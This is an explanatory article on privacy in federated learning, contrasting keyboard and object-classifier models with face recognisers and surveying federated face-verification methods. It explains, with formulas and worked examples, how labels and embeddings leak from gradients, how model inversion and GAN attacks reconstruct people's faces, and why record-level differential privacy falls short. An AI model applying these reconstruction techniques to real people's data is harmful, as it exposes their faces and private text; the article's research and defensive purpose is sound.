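# Privacy When Phones Train Shared Models: Keyboards and Photo Classifiers Compared with Face Recognition

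## How phones train a shared model, and two kinds of thing it can learn

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held separately by many phones or organisations. In its classic form, the data stays where it is, and each device trains the model on its own examples and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists what Google has since trained this way for Android, including next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and smart replies. Apple built a similar system, which contributed to Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard.

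The changes a phone sends back come from private data, so both they and the finished model can carry traces of it. How much that matters depends a lot on what the model is for. A keyboard model has to learn which word tends to follow another, which is much the same for everybody, whereas a face recogniser has to learn what distinguishes one person from the next.

### One round of federated averaging

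The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions fall from the right answers. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random set of phones and sends each of them the current parameters.
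2. Each phone trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back its new parameters or, equivalently, its update: the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

If phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples, the phones in the round have $n$ between them, and phone $k$ ends with parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, then the new shared model is

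$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}.$$

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 and only two phones take part. A phone with 300 examples moves it to 0.54 and a phone with 100 examples moves it to 0.46. The server sets it to 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52.

The amount of work a phone does in step 2 is adjustable. At minimum, it computes a single gradient over all its data and takes one step. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With only one step, the update is the gradient times a small negative constant, so anyone who has one can compute the other. The advance in 2016 was to let each phone take many steps before sending its update, because communication limits phones far more than computation does.

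McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained neural networks gives a usable model. They used pairs of small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 images. The averaged network had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same parameters, but it was bad when they had started from different random ones. The same-start result is the relevant one for federated averaging, because every phone in a round starts from the same model.

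Some tasks need no hand labeling because the labels can be inferred from what users already do. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, gives clicks and typed words as examples. A keyboard is the ideal case because the next word the user types is the correct answer for the model's prediction.

Daly and colleagues give figures for a real run of this older system, on a Japanese keyboard model. It took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, or one round roughly every 18 minutes, with 6,500 phones in each. Over that time the servers saw 35.5 million phones that were available, meaning on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged, but only 8.5 million of them contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never managed to finish it. The 8.5 million that did contribute must have done so a little over twice each on average.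 (Google's newer system has phones upload encrypted training data instead, for processing inside protected server hardware.)

### Who sees what

An update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less in general. They also put a warning in a footnote. If a simple model treats text as an unordered set of words, the non-zero entries of its gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. So it matters who gets to look. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey of the field, sorts the possible observers by their point of access:

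| Observer | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Someone who controls a participating phone | The shared model, in each round that the phone joins |
| Someone who controls the server | Every message from every phone, in all rounds |
| Engineers and analysts | Whatever the system releases to them, which may include many versions of the model from several training runs |
| Everyone else | The finished model: its predictions alone, or all its parameters if they fully compromise a phone that has it |

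The server has by far the best view of the phones' updates. Most research assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the procedure but tries to learn what they can from the messages it receives. A malicious server also tampers with the training. *No More Guessing* (2026), for example, assumes a server that alters the parameters before sending them out, so that the returning updates reveal more. It also assumes that the phones apply the parameters without checking them and that the server cannot change the model's architecture.

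Other participants see less, but they can still learn something about each other's updates. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a participant can subtract one round's model from the next to get the round's combined updates, then subtract its own to get everyone else's. With only two participants, the result is exactly what the other one sent. With 6,500 phones in a round, it combines 6,499 updates, so any one phone's is hard to pick out. Google also typically let a given phone contribute only once in several days, so an ordinary phone would rarely receive two consecutive models. The attack is therefore a much bigger worry when a handful of hospitals train a model together than when phones train a keyboard model.

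Membership inference is the simplest attack any of these observers can attempt. The observer takes an exact example, such as one particular photo, and tries to work out whether it was in the training data. This can expose private information when everyone in the training set shares a sensitive trait, as with a model trained only on patients who have a certain disease.

Two protections are common, and each guards against a different observer. The first, secure aggregation, uses cryptography to let the server compute the sum of many updates without access to any single one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) explains that, for a keyboard, the sum would show that one or more users wrote a given word, but not which users. Secure aggregation does not limit what information the sum or the finished model contains.

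Differential privacy does address the finished model, by using random noise to limit how much the result can depend on any one contribution. Record-level differential privacy limits the influence of a single training example, such as one sentence or one photo. User-level differential privacy limits the influence of everything one user contributed. This is a stronger guarantee, since a person may type thousands of sentences. Melis and colleagues note that record-level differential privacy limits membership inference but does not stop an observer from inferring something that holds across a group of records, such as who wrote them.

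### Models of common things and models of people

A shared model is user-agnostic if its outputs stand for things common to all users, such as words or kinds of object. It is user-specific if its outputs, or some of its parameters, stand for individual people. A keyboard model is user-agnostic and a face recogniser is user-specific, though there is no settled vocabulary for this difference. Users of a user-specific model still share one model rather than each getting a private copy.

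The next-word model in Gboard, Google's keyboard, is user-agnostic because each of its outputs represents a word rather than a user. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the model from the app. It has 9,502 outputs, one for each entry in its dictionary. The network condenses the words typed so far into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 96) that represents the input. Each dictionary entry has its own list of 96 numbers in the last layer, called its class vector. To score a word, the model multiplies the embedding and the word's class vector number by number, adds up the products, and adds the word's bias, which is a single number. A function called softmax then turns the 9,502 scores into probabilities.

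An object classifier works the same way with photos. *FLAIR* (2022), a dataset for this kind of federated learning, contains public pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, grouped by the user who posted them so that each user can stand in for a phone. Its labels come from a list of 1,628 kinds of object, so a class vector here stands for something like a chair. The curators used a face-detection model to remove pictures with faces, then had people check the rest for anything that might identify someone.

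A face verifier, the sort of model that might unlock a phone, differs on this point. *Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without Sharing Embeddings* (Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier that computes the embedding of a new photo and accepts the person if that embedding is close enough to a stored reference. In training, each person is a separate class, and each phone normally has photos of only one class, its owner. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) treats the class vectors in this setting as highly sensitive, because someone could use them to identify users. The class vectors and stored references make the model user-specific, even though its final answer is a yes or no that sounds as generic as "chair".

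Most of the network, though, is not tied to any particular person. The layers that turn a face into an embedding must also work on strangers, or the system could not reject an impostor who was not in the training data. If a company discarded the class vectors after training and shipped only those layers, it would remove the parts that explicitly represent the participants. It would still need to test whether the remaining layers hold other traces of them.

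### Finding a face and recognising it

How private a model's inputs are doesn't determine which kind of thing it learns. Keyboard data includes passwords and intimate messages, yet the model's outputs are ordinary words. Faces are a clearer example, because two models can take the same photos and learn different kinds of thing.

Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and where. Face recognition determines whose face it is. Google's documentation for a detector that developers can build into phone apps says that it "detects faces, it does not recognize people". The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes recognition as a chain of three parts: a detector finds the face, a feature extractor turns it into an embedding, and a comparator takes two embeddings and returns a similarity score. Every such system therefore includes a detector, but the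 detector alone does not identify anyone, and it would still be user-agnostic even if it were trained on millions of selfies.

Recognition comes in two forms. Verification compares a face with one known person, as when a phone unlocks, and identification searches a database for a match. Sources disagree on what else the term covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, and cites a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office that also counted detection and the estimation of age or sex as facial recognition. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, leaves detection out but includes any analysis of a "faceprint", its word for the embedding of a face. The US standards institute NIST ran all its tests in one programme until 2023, when it separated identification and verification from tasks such as age estimation,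 which is close to a division by output.

Age and sex estimators fit this division awkwardly. Their outputs are user-agnostic, but a network that estimates sex from a face may well compute features that also distinguish individuals. Melis and colleagues found that updates to a gender classifier could reveal when a specific person first appeared in someone's training photos. So the two labels describe what a model is built to represent, and a user-agnostic model can still leak information about people. The leak happens differently in a model whose classes are individual people. Any useful classifier has to reveal what its classes look like, which is no secret for a class like "chair", but this model reveals people's faces because they are its classes.

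### The gradient at the output layer

One short formula explains much of what an observer can read from an update. Call the embedding $h$, the class vector of class $k$ $w_k$, and its bias $b_k$. The score is $z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the correct class is $c$, the usual loss is $L=-\log p_c$, which is the same as $-z_c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to the score $z_k$, the second term gives $p_k$, and the first gives −1 if $k$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. So

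$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=\begin{cases}p_k-1 & \text{if } k=c,\\ p_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gradient for the bias $b_k$ is this same number, and the gradient for the class vector $w_k$ is this number times the embedding $h$.

In a small example with three classes, the embedding has two numbers, $h=(2,1)$. The class vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and all biases are zero. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The second class is the right answer.

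| Class | Probability | Gradient at the score | Gradient for the class vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 | (1.330, 0.665) |
| 2 (correct) | 0.245 | −0.755 | (−1.511, −0.755) |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.090 | (0.180, 0.090) |

Exactly one number in the third column is negative, and it marks the correct class. This is no accident of the example, since a probability always lies between 0 and 1. The last column gives away more: every row is a multiple of $(2,1)$, the embedding. An observer who also has the bias gradients, which equal the third column, can divide and recover the embedding exactly, since −1.511 / −0.755 is 2 and −0.755 / −0.755 is 1. (An update has the opposite signs, because training subtracts the gradient, but the information is the same.)

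Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, used the sign rule to read labels from gradients on three image datasets and got every label right. An earlier method, which searched for labels by trial and error, got between 79% and 90% right. One of the datasets consists of photos of 5,749 people, with a class for each person, so its leaked labels were identities.

Their rule needs the gradient of one example at a time, whereas a phone normally combines many, but part of the rule still works for a batch. The batch gradient for the bias of class $k$ is the sum of $p_k$ over all the examples minus the number of examples whose correct class is $k$. Only examples of class $k$ can make this total negative, so a negative total proves that the class occurred. A positive total is weaker evidence of absence, because the model may have given $k$ a high probability on other examples. Photos with several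 objects fit the same pattern if the classifier gives each object its own yes-or-no probability, because the gradient is then $p_k-1$ for the objects present and $p_k$ for the rest.

For the keyboard, the correct class is the word the user typed next, so the leaked labels are the words of the text without their order. An object classifier's label, such as "chair", does not reproduce the photo in this way, a contrast that Suliman and Leith also draw. For a face recogniser with a softmax layer, the label is a person, and the gradient for that person's class vector is a multiple of their face embedding. The verifiers of Yu and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues are trained with other losses, so this exact formula does not apply to them. The effect on the class vector is still similar in Yu and colleagues' version, because the loss falls as a person's class vector gets closer to the embeddings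 of their photos, and each training step on the phone moves the two together.

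## Why a model can reveal the face of a person it recognises

A finished face recogniser can reveal people's faces even to someone who never saw an update. In a model inversion attack, the attacker picks a person's class and searches for an image that the model assigns to that class with high confidence.

### Searching for a face that the model accepts

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, showed that simple face recognisers can reveal a person's face. Their attacker knows the person's name, which is one of the model's class labels, but has no photo of them. The attacker starts with a black image and computes how making each pixel slightly brighter would change the model's probability for that person. The attacker then shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the probability, and repeats these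 two steps. This is the gradient method used to train models, but it changes the image instead of the parameters.

The simplest recogniser they attacked shows why a face comes out. It has no hidden layers, so the embedding is the photo $x$ itself and each class vector has one number per pixel. With the softmax formula, the direction that raises the probability of person $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x}=w_k-\sum_j p_j w_j.$$

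Each step therefore adds a little of the difference between this person's class vector and the average of everyone's class vectors, where the average is weighted by the current probabilities. These steps build up a picture of how this face differs from the others.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained the models on photos from the AT&T face database, which has ten black-and-white photos each of 40 people. Inverting the simplest model took 1.4 seconds on average, and inverting a network with one hidden layer took about 21 minutes. The researchers then hired crowd workers to match each reconstruction to one of five photos, or to answer that the person was not among them. For the simplest model, the workers were right 75% of the time, against just under 20% for guessing. When the person was among the five, they picked the right photo up to 87% of the time. They did worse with two deeper models,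 whose reconstructions were fainter or blurrier. All the photos shown to the workers came from outside the training set, so the attack had recovered the person's appearance, not just one training photo.

An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different images. That took about a minute for the simplest model, but would have taken 50 to 80 days for each of the others. Rounding the reported probabilities to the nearest 0.05 spoiled the reconstruction. But *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes how later researchers inverted models that return only a label, by making small changes to an image and tracking when the label changed. Rounding also doesn't help in federated learning if every phone receives the parameters.

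### The 2017 attack from inside the training

Deeper networks are harder to invert because the gradient can lead to an image that the model classifies with great confidence but a person can't recognise. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) trained a convolutional network, a common type for images, on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They then tried model inversion on it, which produced no clear digits.

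Hitaj and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The two train in turn, and the generated images become more realistic. Training a GAN normally requires real images. They realised that a participant in collaborative training can do without them, because the shared model has already learned from the victim's photos and can serve as the discriminator.

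Suppose the victim's phone has photos of class $a$. The attacker joins as an ordinary participant, and the attack runs as follows:

1. Everyone agrees on the network's architecture and its classes. The attacker declares a class $c$ that has no real data behind it.
2. The participants train normally until the shared model reaches a certain accuracy.
3. The victim's phone downloads the model, trains on its photos and uploads its changes.
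4. The attacker downloads the new model and trains the generator until the model assigns its images to class $a$.
5. The attacker labels these fakes as class $c$, trains a local copy of the model on them and uploads the changes.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the fakes get closer to the victim's photos.

The false label in step 5 makes the victim's phone reveal more by increasing the gradient at the output layer. Suppose the model gives one of the victim's photos a probability of 0.98 for class $a$. The gradient at that score is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so the phone has almost nothing to correct. After the attacker's upload, the model confuses the real photo with the fakes and gives it 0.60 for $a$ and 0.39 for $c$. The gradient for $a$ is now −0.40, which is 20 times as large, and the one for $c$ is 0.39. To reduce this error, the phone has to train the model to distinguish the real face from the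 fakes, and the distinguishing details go into the next version that the attacker downloads.

In the digit experiments, the victim had images of the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker had 5 to 9 plus the false class. The generator produced recognisable versions of digits the attacker had never held, even when both participants shared only 10% of the parameters. Good images began to appear once the shared model reached 80% accuracy, and they were sharper with the false class than without it.

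For faces, Hitaj and colleagues used the AT&T photos again. In one test, 40 honest participants each had photos of a single person, and a 41st, the attacker, had none. The attacker's generator still produced a face resembling its target. In tests with two participants, some faces came out noisy, which Hitaj and colleagues attributed to the small dataset. The evidence is a set of images that readers must compare by eye, so it is weaker than the 2015 line-ups.

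They did not count every success as a privacy violation, and gave four examples:

- **Medical records.** The generator produces generic records, which may reveal nothing. If all the victim's records come from cancer patients, however, the invented patients will all have cancer too.
- **Pornography.** The generated scenes may look artificial, but they still reveal what kind of pictures the victim keeps.
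- **Speech.** The result is babble, though it may give away the language or the speaker's sex.
- **Photos of Alice.** The generator draws a face that resembles her, much as a police artist works from a witness's description. If she wears glasses or has brown hair, that shows. Some people would still object that it is not her exact face.

Hitaj and colleagues expected the attack to work equally well against Google's federated learning. They were right that secure aggregation does not block it, because the attacker needs only the shared model, not individual updates. But they tested a system in which at most a few dozen participants took turns, whereas in federated averaging the server would mix the attacker's upload with thousands of others. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, also judge the attack poorly suited to consumer devices because it needs a lot of computation.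 An ordinary phone would also rarely get two turns close together. The server's operator is not limited by computing power or by having to wait for a turn.

### Inverting face recognisers today

The 2017 attack is now mostly of historical interest, because an attacker no longer needs to take part in the training. Current attacks start with a generator that has already learned from public photos what faces look like. The attacker searches over the generator's input $w$ for an image $G(w)$ that the finished model assigns to person $y$:

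$$\min_w\;-\log P(y\mid G(w))+\lambda L_{\text{prior}}(w).$$

The first term rewards a match with the person, the second keeps the result looking like a plausible face, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search is much less likely to end in noise than a search over raw pixels, because nearly every image the generator can produce is a face.

Published success rates are very high. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) attacked a network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photos, with full access to the network's parameters. A standard attack succeeded for 82% of its reconstructions, and for 97% after they changed the loss and made the search steps ten times larger.

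These figures depend heavily on which classifier scores the results. Usually it is a second classifier trained on the same people as the target model, and an attack counts as successful if this classifier identifies the right person. When Smith and colleagues scored the images behind the 82% figure with a classifier trained to rely more on visible facial structure, it identified only 46% of them correctly. The same change raised the rate from 43% to 90% for a target model that had itself been trained that way, so the usual classifier can either overstate or understate an attack's success.

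*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) instead used Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 as the judge. Gemini was shown a reconstruction next to four real photos and asked whether they were of the same person. In a check using only real photos, it accepted 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones. The table below gives some of the results, with the names of published attacks in the first column. FFHQ is a collection of ordinary face photos, and MetFaces is a collection of faces from works of art.

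| Attack | Photos behind the target model | Images behind the generator | Success, usual judge | Success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 99% | 74% |

None of the 27 set-ups that Ho and colleagues examined reached 80% by Gemini's judgement. The most informative result is for MetFaces, where the usual judge's score indicates a serious leak, but Gemini detected a likeness less often than it did between real photos of different people. A control experiment points to the cause. The usual judge accepted 89% of the PPA reconstructions that did not resemble the person, but only 0.9% of random real faces to which the researchers had assigned an identity. The judge was trained on the same task and the same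 people as the target model, so the two tend to misclassify the same images.

The 97% in the newer work also comes from the usual judge, and probably overstates how many of those faces a person would recognise. But 28% is still a lot of recognisable faces for an attacker who starts with no photo of the target. The last two rows show how much the attacker gains from a generator trained on similar pictures.

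Human likeness is one sensible standard for judging an attack. *DiffMI* (2025) uses another, counting an attack as a true breach if the reconstructed face matches the person on recognisers that the attacker did not target. This standard makes sense if a thief wants to get past a face lock and doesn't care what the image looks like to a human. But the control experiment by Ho and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a match on a second model proves little about likeness if both models were trained on photos of the same people.

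Defences have done worse under better attacks. Negative label smoothing held the standard attack to 10.5% on FaceScrub, but Smith and colleagues raised this to 69% with their changes to the attack. Among the models they tested, those that better withstood small malicious changes to their input also tended to leak more. They leave open whether a practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

### A likeness of the class

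Inversion and the GAN attack both produce a class representative, a synthetic example that looks typical of a class. Melis and colleagues object that this is not the same as recovering training data. The example resembles the training images only when all members of the class look alike. Handwritten 9s look much alike, so a generated 9 resembles those in the training set. Likewise, all the photos in one person's class show the same face, so a generated example resembles that person.

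To show the opposite case, they ran a GAN attack on a model that classifies faces by gender. For the class "female", the attack produced a generic woman's face, which did not reveal whether a specific woman's photo had been in the training set. They add that there was no evidence that the GANs of 2017 could even tell a training photo from another photo of the same class. They think the attack merely shows that machine learning works.

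This supports the division between user-agnostic and user-specific models. A representative of the class "chair" or "female" averages over many people's photos, so it reveals little about any one person. It would reveal more if only a few people had supplied the photos, or if they all had the same unusual chair.

Melis and colleagues' second objection is that the active attack with the false label assumes one participant holds all the training data for a class. The attack works by overfitting the shared model's representation of the class to that participant's data. They knew of no deployment where one participant held all the data for a class. The objection is sound for a keyboard or a photo classifier, because millions of people type "the" and many have photos of chairs.

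It fails for later face verifiers, like those of Yu and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues, where one phone does hold a whole class. The test with 41 participants had the same layout. *Deep learning and differential privacy notes* (maidousj, 2019) quotes a related criticism from the privacy researcher Frank McSherry, that a sensible learning method should not describe a class in detail that comes from a single person. This is good advice for a digit classifier, but a system that has to recognise one particular person cannot follow it.

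The attack still needs the victim's class. In the 2017 experiments, every participant could download the part of the model that represented the other people. If phones received only the layers that compute embeddings, another participant would have no class to aim the generator at. Anyone who obtained the class vectors or stored references would still have a target, and *LBFTI* (2026) describes how to rebuild a face from a stored embedding.

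### Why protecting each photo does not protect the face

Hitaj and colleagues argued that record-level differential privacy cannot stop their attack. The definition shows why. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it with privacy budget $\varepsilon$ if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one photo and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

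A smaller $\varepsilon$ means one photo can make less difference. But if Alice has contributed ten photos, removing one leaves nine of the same face, and the model can still learn what she looks like. Removing her face from the training set means removing all ten. Applying the inequality ten times gives a factor of $e^{10\varepsilon}$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the limit is about 2.7 for one photo and about 22,000 for all ten. User-level differential privacy solves this problem by applying the limit to all ten photos together.

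The experiments add little to this argument. Hitaj and colleagues' attack succeeded with budgets of 100 and 10 for each parameter. At 0.01, both the attack and the training failed. They conceded that budgets as large as those in the system they attacked may have little effect, and McSherry gave an example of how little a budget of 100 can protect. A program holding a secret 64-bit number draws two random 64-bit numbers. If they are equal, it publishes their common value, and otherwise it publishes the secret. The secret stays hidden with a probability of only about 1 in $2^{64}$, yet the program satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=\ln 2^{128}\approx 88.7$. A budget of 10 per parameter is no better once it is added up over thousands of parameters.

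McSherry also disputed that the attacked system was record-level, because its designers had set a privacy budget for each participant. But the designers also described their goal as protecting individual points in the training data. The budgets were so large that the distinction made no practical difference.

### Whether a likeness counts as a breach

Melis and colleagues call something a privacy violation only if the attacker learns more about the training inputs than about other members of the same class. Vitaly Shmatikov, who co-wrote that paper and helped design the system that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, had proposed a similar test in a 2017 lecture, *Privacy in the Year 2027*. He defined a breach as the gap between what a model reveals about a member of its training set and what it reveals about an arbitrary member of the population.

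*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), written during a dispute over the US census, gives a good reason for such a test. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, because researchers had established the link before he was born. If every inference about a person counted as a privacy violation, most of science would too.

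In a face recogniser, Alice's class consists of all possible photos of Alice. A reconstructed face resembles her training photos no more than it resembles a photo she takes next week, so it is not a breach by the criterion of Melis and colleagues. The 2015 line-ups fit this description, since the workers matched the reconstructions to photos outside the training set.

The comparison with Mr S fails because researchers could discover the risks of smoking without him, but nobody can train a model to recognise Alice without pictures of her. If her phone had not taken part, the model would have no class with her face. The attacker therefore learns a great deal about Alice that depends on her participation, though nothing special about any one of her photos. The test finds this breach only if it compares training with and without all of a person's photos, rather than a single photo. That is the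 relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to let their phone take part. It also finds no breach in the generic woman's face, which would hardly change if one of many women withdrew her photos.

Melis and colleagues doubt that a good classifier can hide what its classes look like, or that it should. They may well be right, but then building a classifier with people as its classes harms those people's privacy. How much it harms them depends partly on what the attacker already knows. Someone who has Alice's name may find better pictures of her online. But a class label can also be a meaningless code. Hitaj and colleagues point out that a class of horse pictures labelled "jj3h221f" would still yield pictures of horses. In the same way, a face recovered from a class labelled with an anonymous account number could show whose account it is.

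## Training face and voice verification when each phone holds one person

An inversion attack can use a class vector as its target, so keeping the vector on its owner's phone would be safest. But a verifier learns to reject strangers by comparing people with each other, and each phone has data from only one person. The class vectors, or some substitute for them, therefore have to influence each other across phones without revealing anyone's face.

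### Pull, push and collapse

Let $g(x)$ be the embedding of a photo or voice clip $x$, and $w_y$ the class vector of the person $y$ it belongs to. Yu and colleagues give a typical training loss for a verifier, which has two terms:

$$\ell(x,y)=\underbrace{\alpha\,d(g(x),w_y)^2}_{\text{pull}}+\underbrace{\beta\sum_{c\neq y}\max\{0,\;\nu-d(g(x),w_c)\}^2}_{\text{push}}.$$

Here $d$ is a distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The pull brings the embedding and the owner's class vector closer together. The push moves the embedding away from everyone else's class vectors until it is at least a margin $\nu$ from each.

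A phone can compute the pull from its owner's photos and class vector. To compute the push, it would need everyone else's class vectors, which Hosseini and colleagues consider too sensitive to share because the verifier checks people against them.

If the phones train with the pull alone, the model collapses. A network could ignore its input and always output the same point $p$, with every class vector also equal to $p$. All the distances would be zero, so the pull would be zero, its minimum. This network would accept anybody as anybody, but no phone has data that would raise its loss. The push rules out this network by giving it a high loss, which would be 999 on every photo with 1,000 people, a margin of 1 and $\beta=1$.

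Collapse also happens in practice. Yu and colleagues simulated phones that each had pictures of a single kind of object. A classifier trained with the pull alone was right about 10% of the time with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, no better than guessing. *FedFace* (Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain, 2021) reports that training a good face recogniser with the pull alone lowered its accuracy from 99.15% to 68.88% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test in which the model decides whether two photos show the same person.

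### Who gets to see the class vectors

Five published methods avoid the collapse, and they differ mainly in what leaves the phone. Yu and colleagues created FedAwS, which Aggarwal and colleagues adapted to faces as FedFace. FedUV, by Hosseini and colleagues, uses secret codes instead of learned class vectors. *IPFed* (Kaga, Suzuki and Takahashi, 2023) keeps FedFace's design but disguises the vectors. In *FedHide* (Park and Yun, 2024), phones share blurred versions of the vectors.

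| Method | What the server receives in place of a class vector | What other phones receive |
|---|---|---|
| FedAwS and FedFace | The class vector itself | Nothing |
| FedUV | Nothing | Nothing |
| IPFed | The class vector after a secret rotation | Nothing |
| FedHide | A blend of the class vector with similar people's blends | The same blend |

With all five, the server also receives each phone's changes to the shared network, so "nothing" in the table means only that the phone does not deliberately send anything else.

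### Letting the server do the pushing

In FedAwS, short for Federated Averaging with Spreadout, each phone receives the network and its own class vector, trains both with the pull, and sends both back. The server averages the networks as usual but keeps the class vectors separate. It then moves them apart by taking a gradient step on

$$\text{reg}(W)=\sum_{c}\sum_{c'\neq c}\max\{0,\;\nu-d(w_c,w_{c'})\}^2 .$$

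This is the same as the original push, except that it acts between two class vectors instead of between a photo's embedding and a class vector. The server can therefore compute it without any photos.

The substitution works because the pull keeps each person's embeddings near their class vector. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in terms of $\epsilon$, the average distance between an embedding and its own class vector, and $\rho$, the distance between the two closest class vectors. An embedding can be misclassified only if it is at least $\rho/2$ from its own vector, which happens with probability at most $2\epsilon/\rho$. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 1, the model misclassifies at most 20% of inputs. The phones' updates are meant to reduce $\epsilon$, and the server's are meant to increase $\rho$.

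FedAwS nearly matched ordinary training on small pictures of 100 kinds of object, with 69.6% accuracy against 70.0%. Yu and colleagues had face and speaker recognition in mind but did not test either. They used text benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of labels to imitate a system with a huge number of users. On Amazon670K, FedAwS put a correct label first 33.1% of the time, against 35.2% for ordinary training. The gap was larger on WikiLSHTC, at 37.2% against 54.1%.

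They also tried the simplest private alternative, giving each class a fixed random vector. This worked well for ten classes because ten random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. On Amazon670K, which has 670,091 labels, accuracy fell to 4.3%.

Aggarwal and colleagues then tested the idea on 10,000 people from a public collection of face photos. They trained a recogniser on 9,000 of them in the ordinary way and gave each of the other 1,000 a simulated phone. The table shows how much these extra people improved the recogniser. The last two columns show, for the harder tests IJB-A and IJB-C, the share of genuine pairs that the recogniser accepts when its threshold is set to accept 0.1% of impostors.

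| Training on the extra 1,000 people | LFW | IJB-A | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.15% | 81.43% | 84.78% |
| On phones, pull alone | 68.88% | 19.75% | 14.04% |
| On phones, fixed random class vectors | 94.61% | 70.13% | 69.30% |
| On phones, FedFace | 99.28% | 83.79% | 88.21% |
| All photos on one server | 99.32% | 84.18% | 88.76% |

FedFace achieved most of the improvement that the company would have gained by collecting the photos. But that improvement may be hard to reproduce. When Kaga and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same split of 9,000 and 1,000 people, FedFace raised the IJB-A figure only from 74.21% to 74.76%, and the IJB-C figure fell from 80.60% to 79.77%.

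FedFace makes the exposure worse by having each phone set its first class vector to the average embedding of its owner's photos, which cuts training from 450 rounds to 200. The server therefore receives something very close to an average face embedding for each person in the first round. Secure aggregation could hide the phones' changes to the network, but not these vectors, because the server has to compare them with each other one by one.

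### Secret codewords instead of class vectors

FedUV (Federated User Verification) needs no push because it fixes the targets in advance. Each person gets a secret codeword $v$, a list of $c$ entries, each 1 or −1. A matrix $W$, which is part of the shared model, turns the embedding into $c$ numbers, and the phone trains the model to make these numbers match its owner's codeword. In effect, each row of $W$ becomes a yes-or-no feature of faces or voices, and the codeword records which of these features its owner has. Two people's embeddings can't collapse onto the same point because their codewords differ and stay fixed.

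The codewords must be unique, far apart and unknown to the server. Hosseini and colleagues achieve this in three steps:

1. The server sends each phone a different ID of 32 bits.
2. The phone adds at least 32 random bits of its own and keeps them secret.
3. The phone feeds the combined bits into an error-correcting code, which appends further bits computed from them.

Engineers normally use error-correcting codes to repair messages that arrive with a few wrong bits, which works only if valid codewords differ in many places. Here the same property helps distinguish one person from another. Any two 127-entry codewords differ in at least 21 places, so they can agree in up to 83% of their entries. With 511 entries, they differ in at least 175 places and agree in at most 66%.

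The loss on each phone is

$$\ell=\max\Big(0,\;1-\tfrac1c\,v^{T}\sigma(Wg(x))\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ rescales the $c$ numbers so that their squares add up to $c$. The quantity $\tfrac1c v^T\sigma(Wg(x))$ is a match score that reaches 1 only when the output equals the codeword. After training, the phone accepts a new face or voice if its score is above a threshold. Each phone chooses its own threshold by collecting some samples from its owner and making sure that, say, 90% of them pass.

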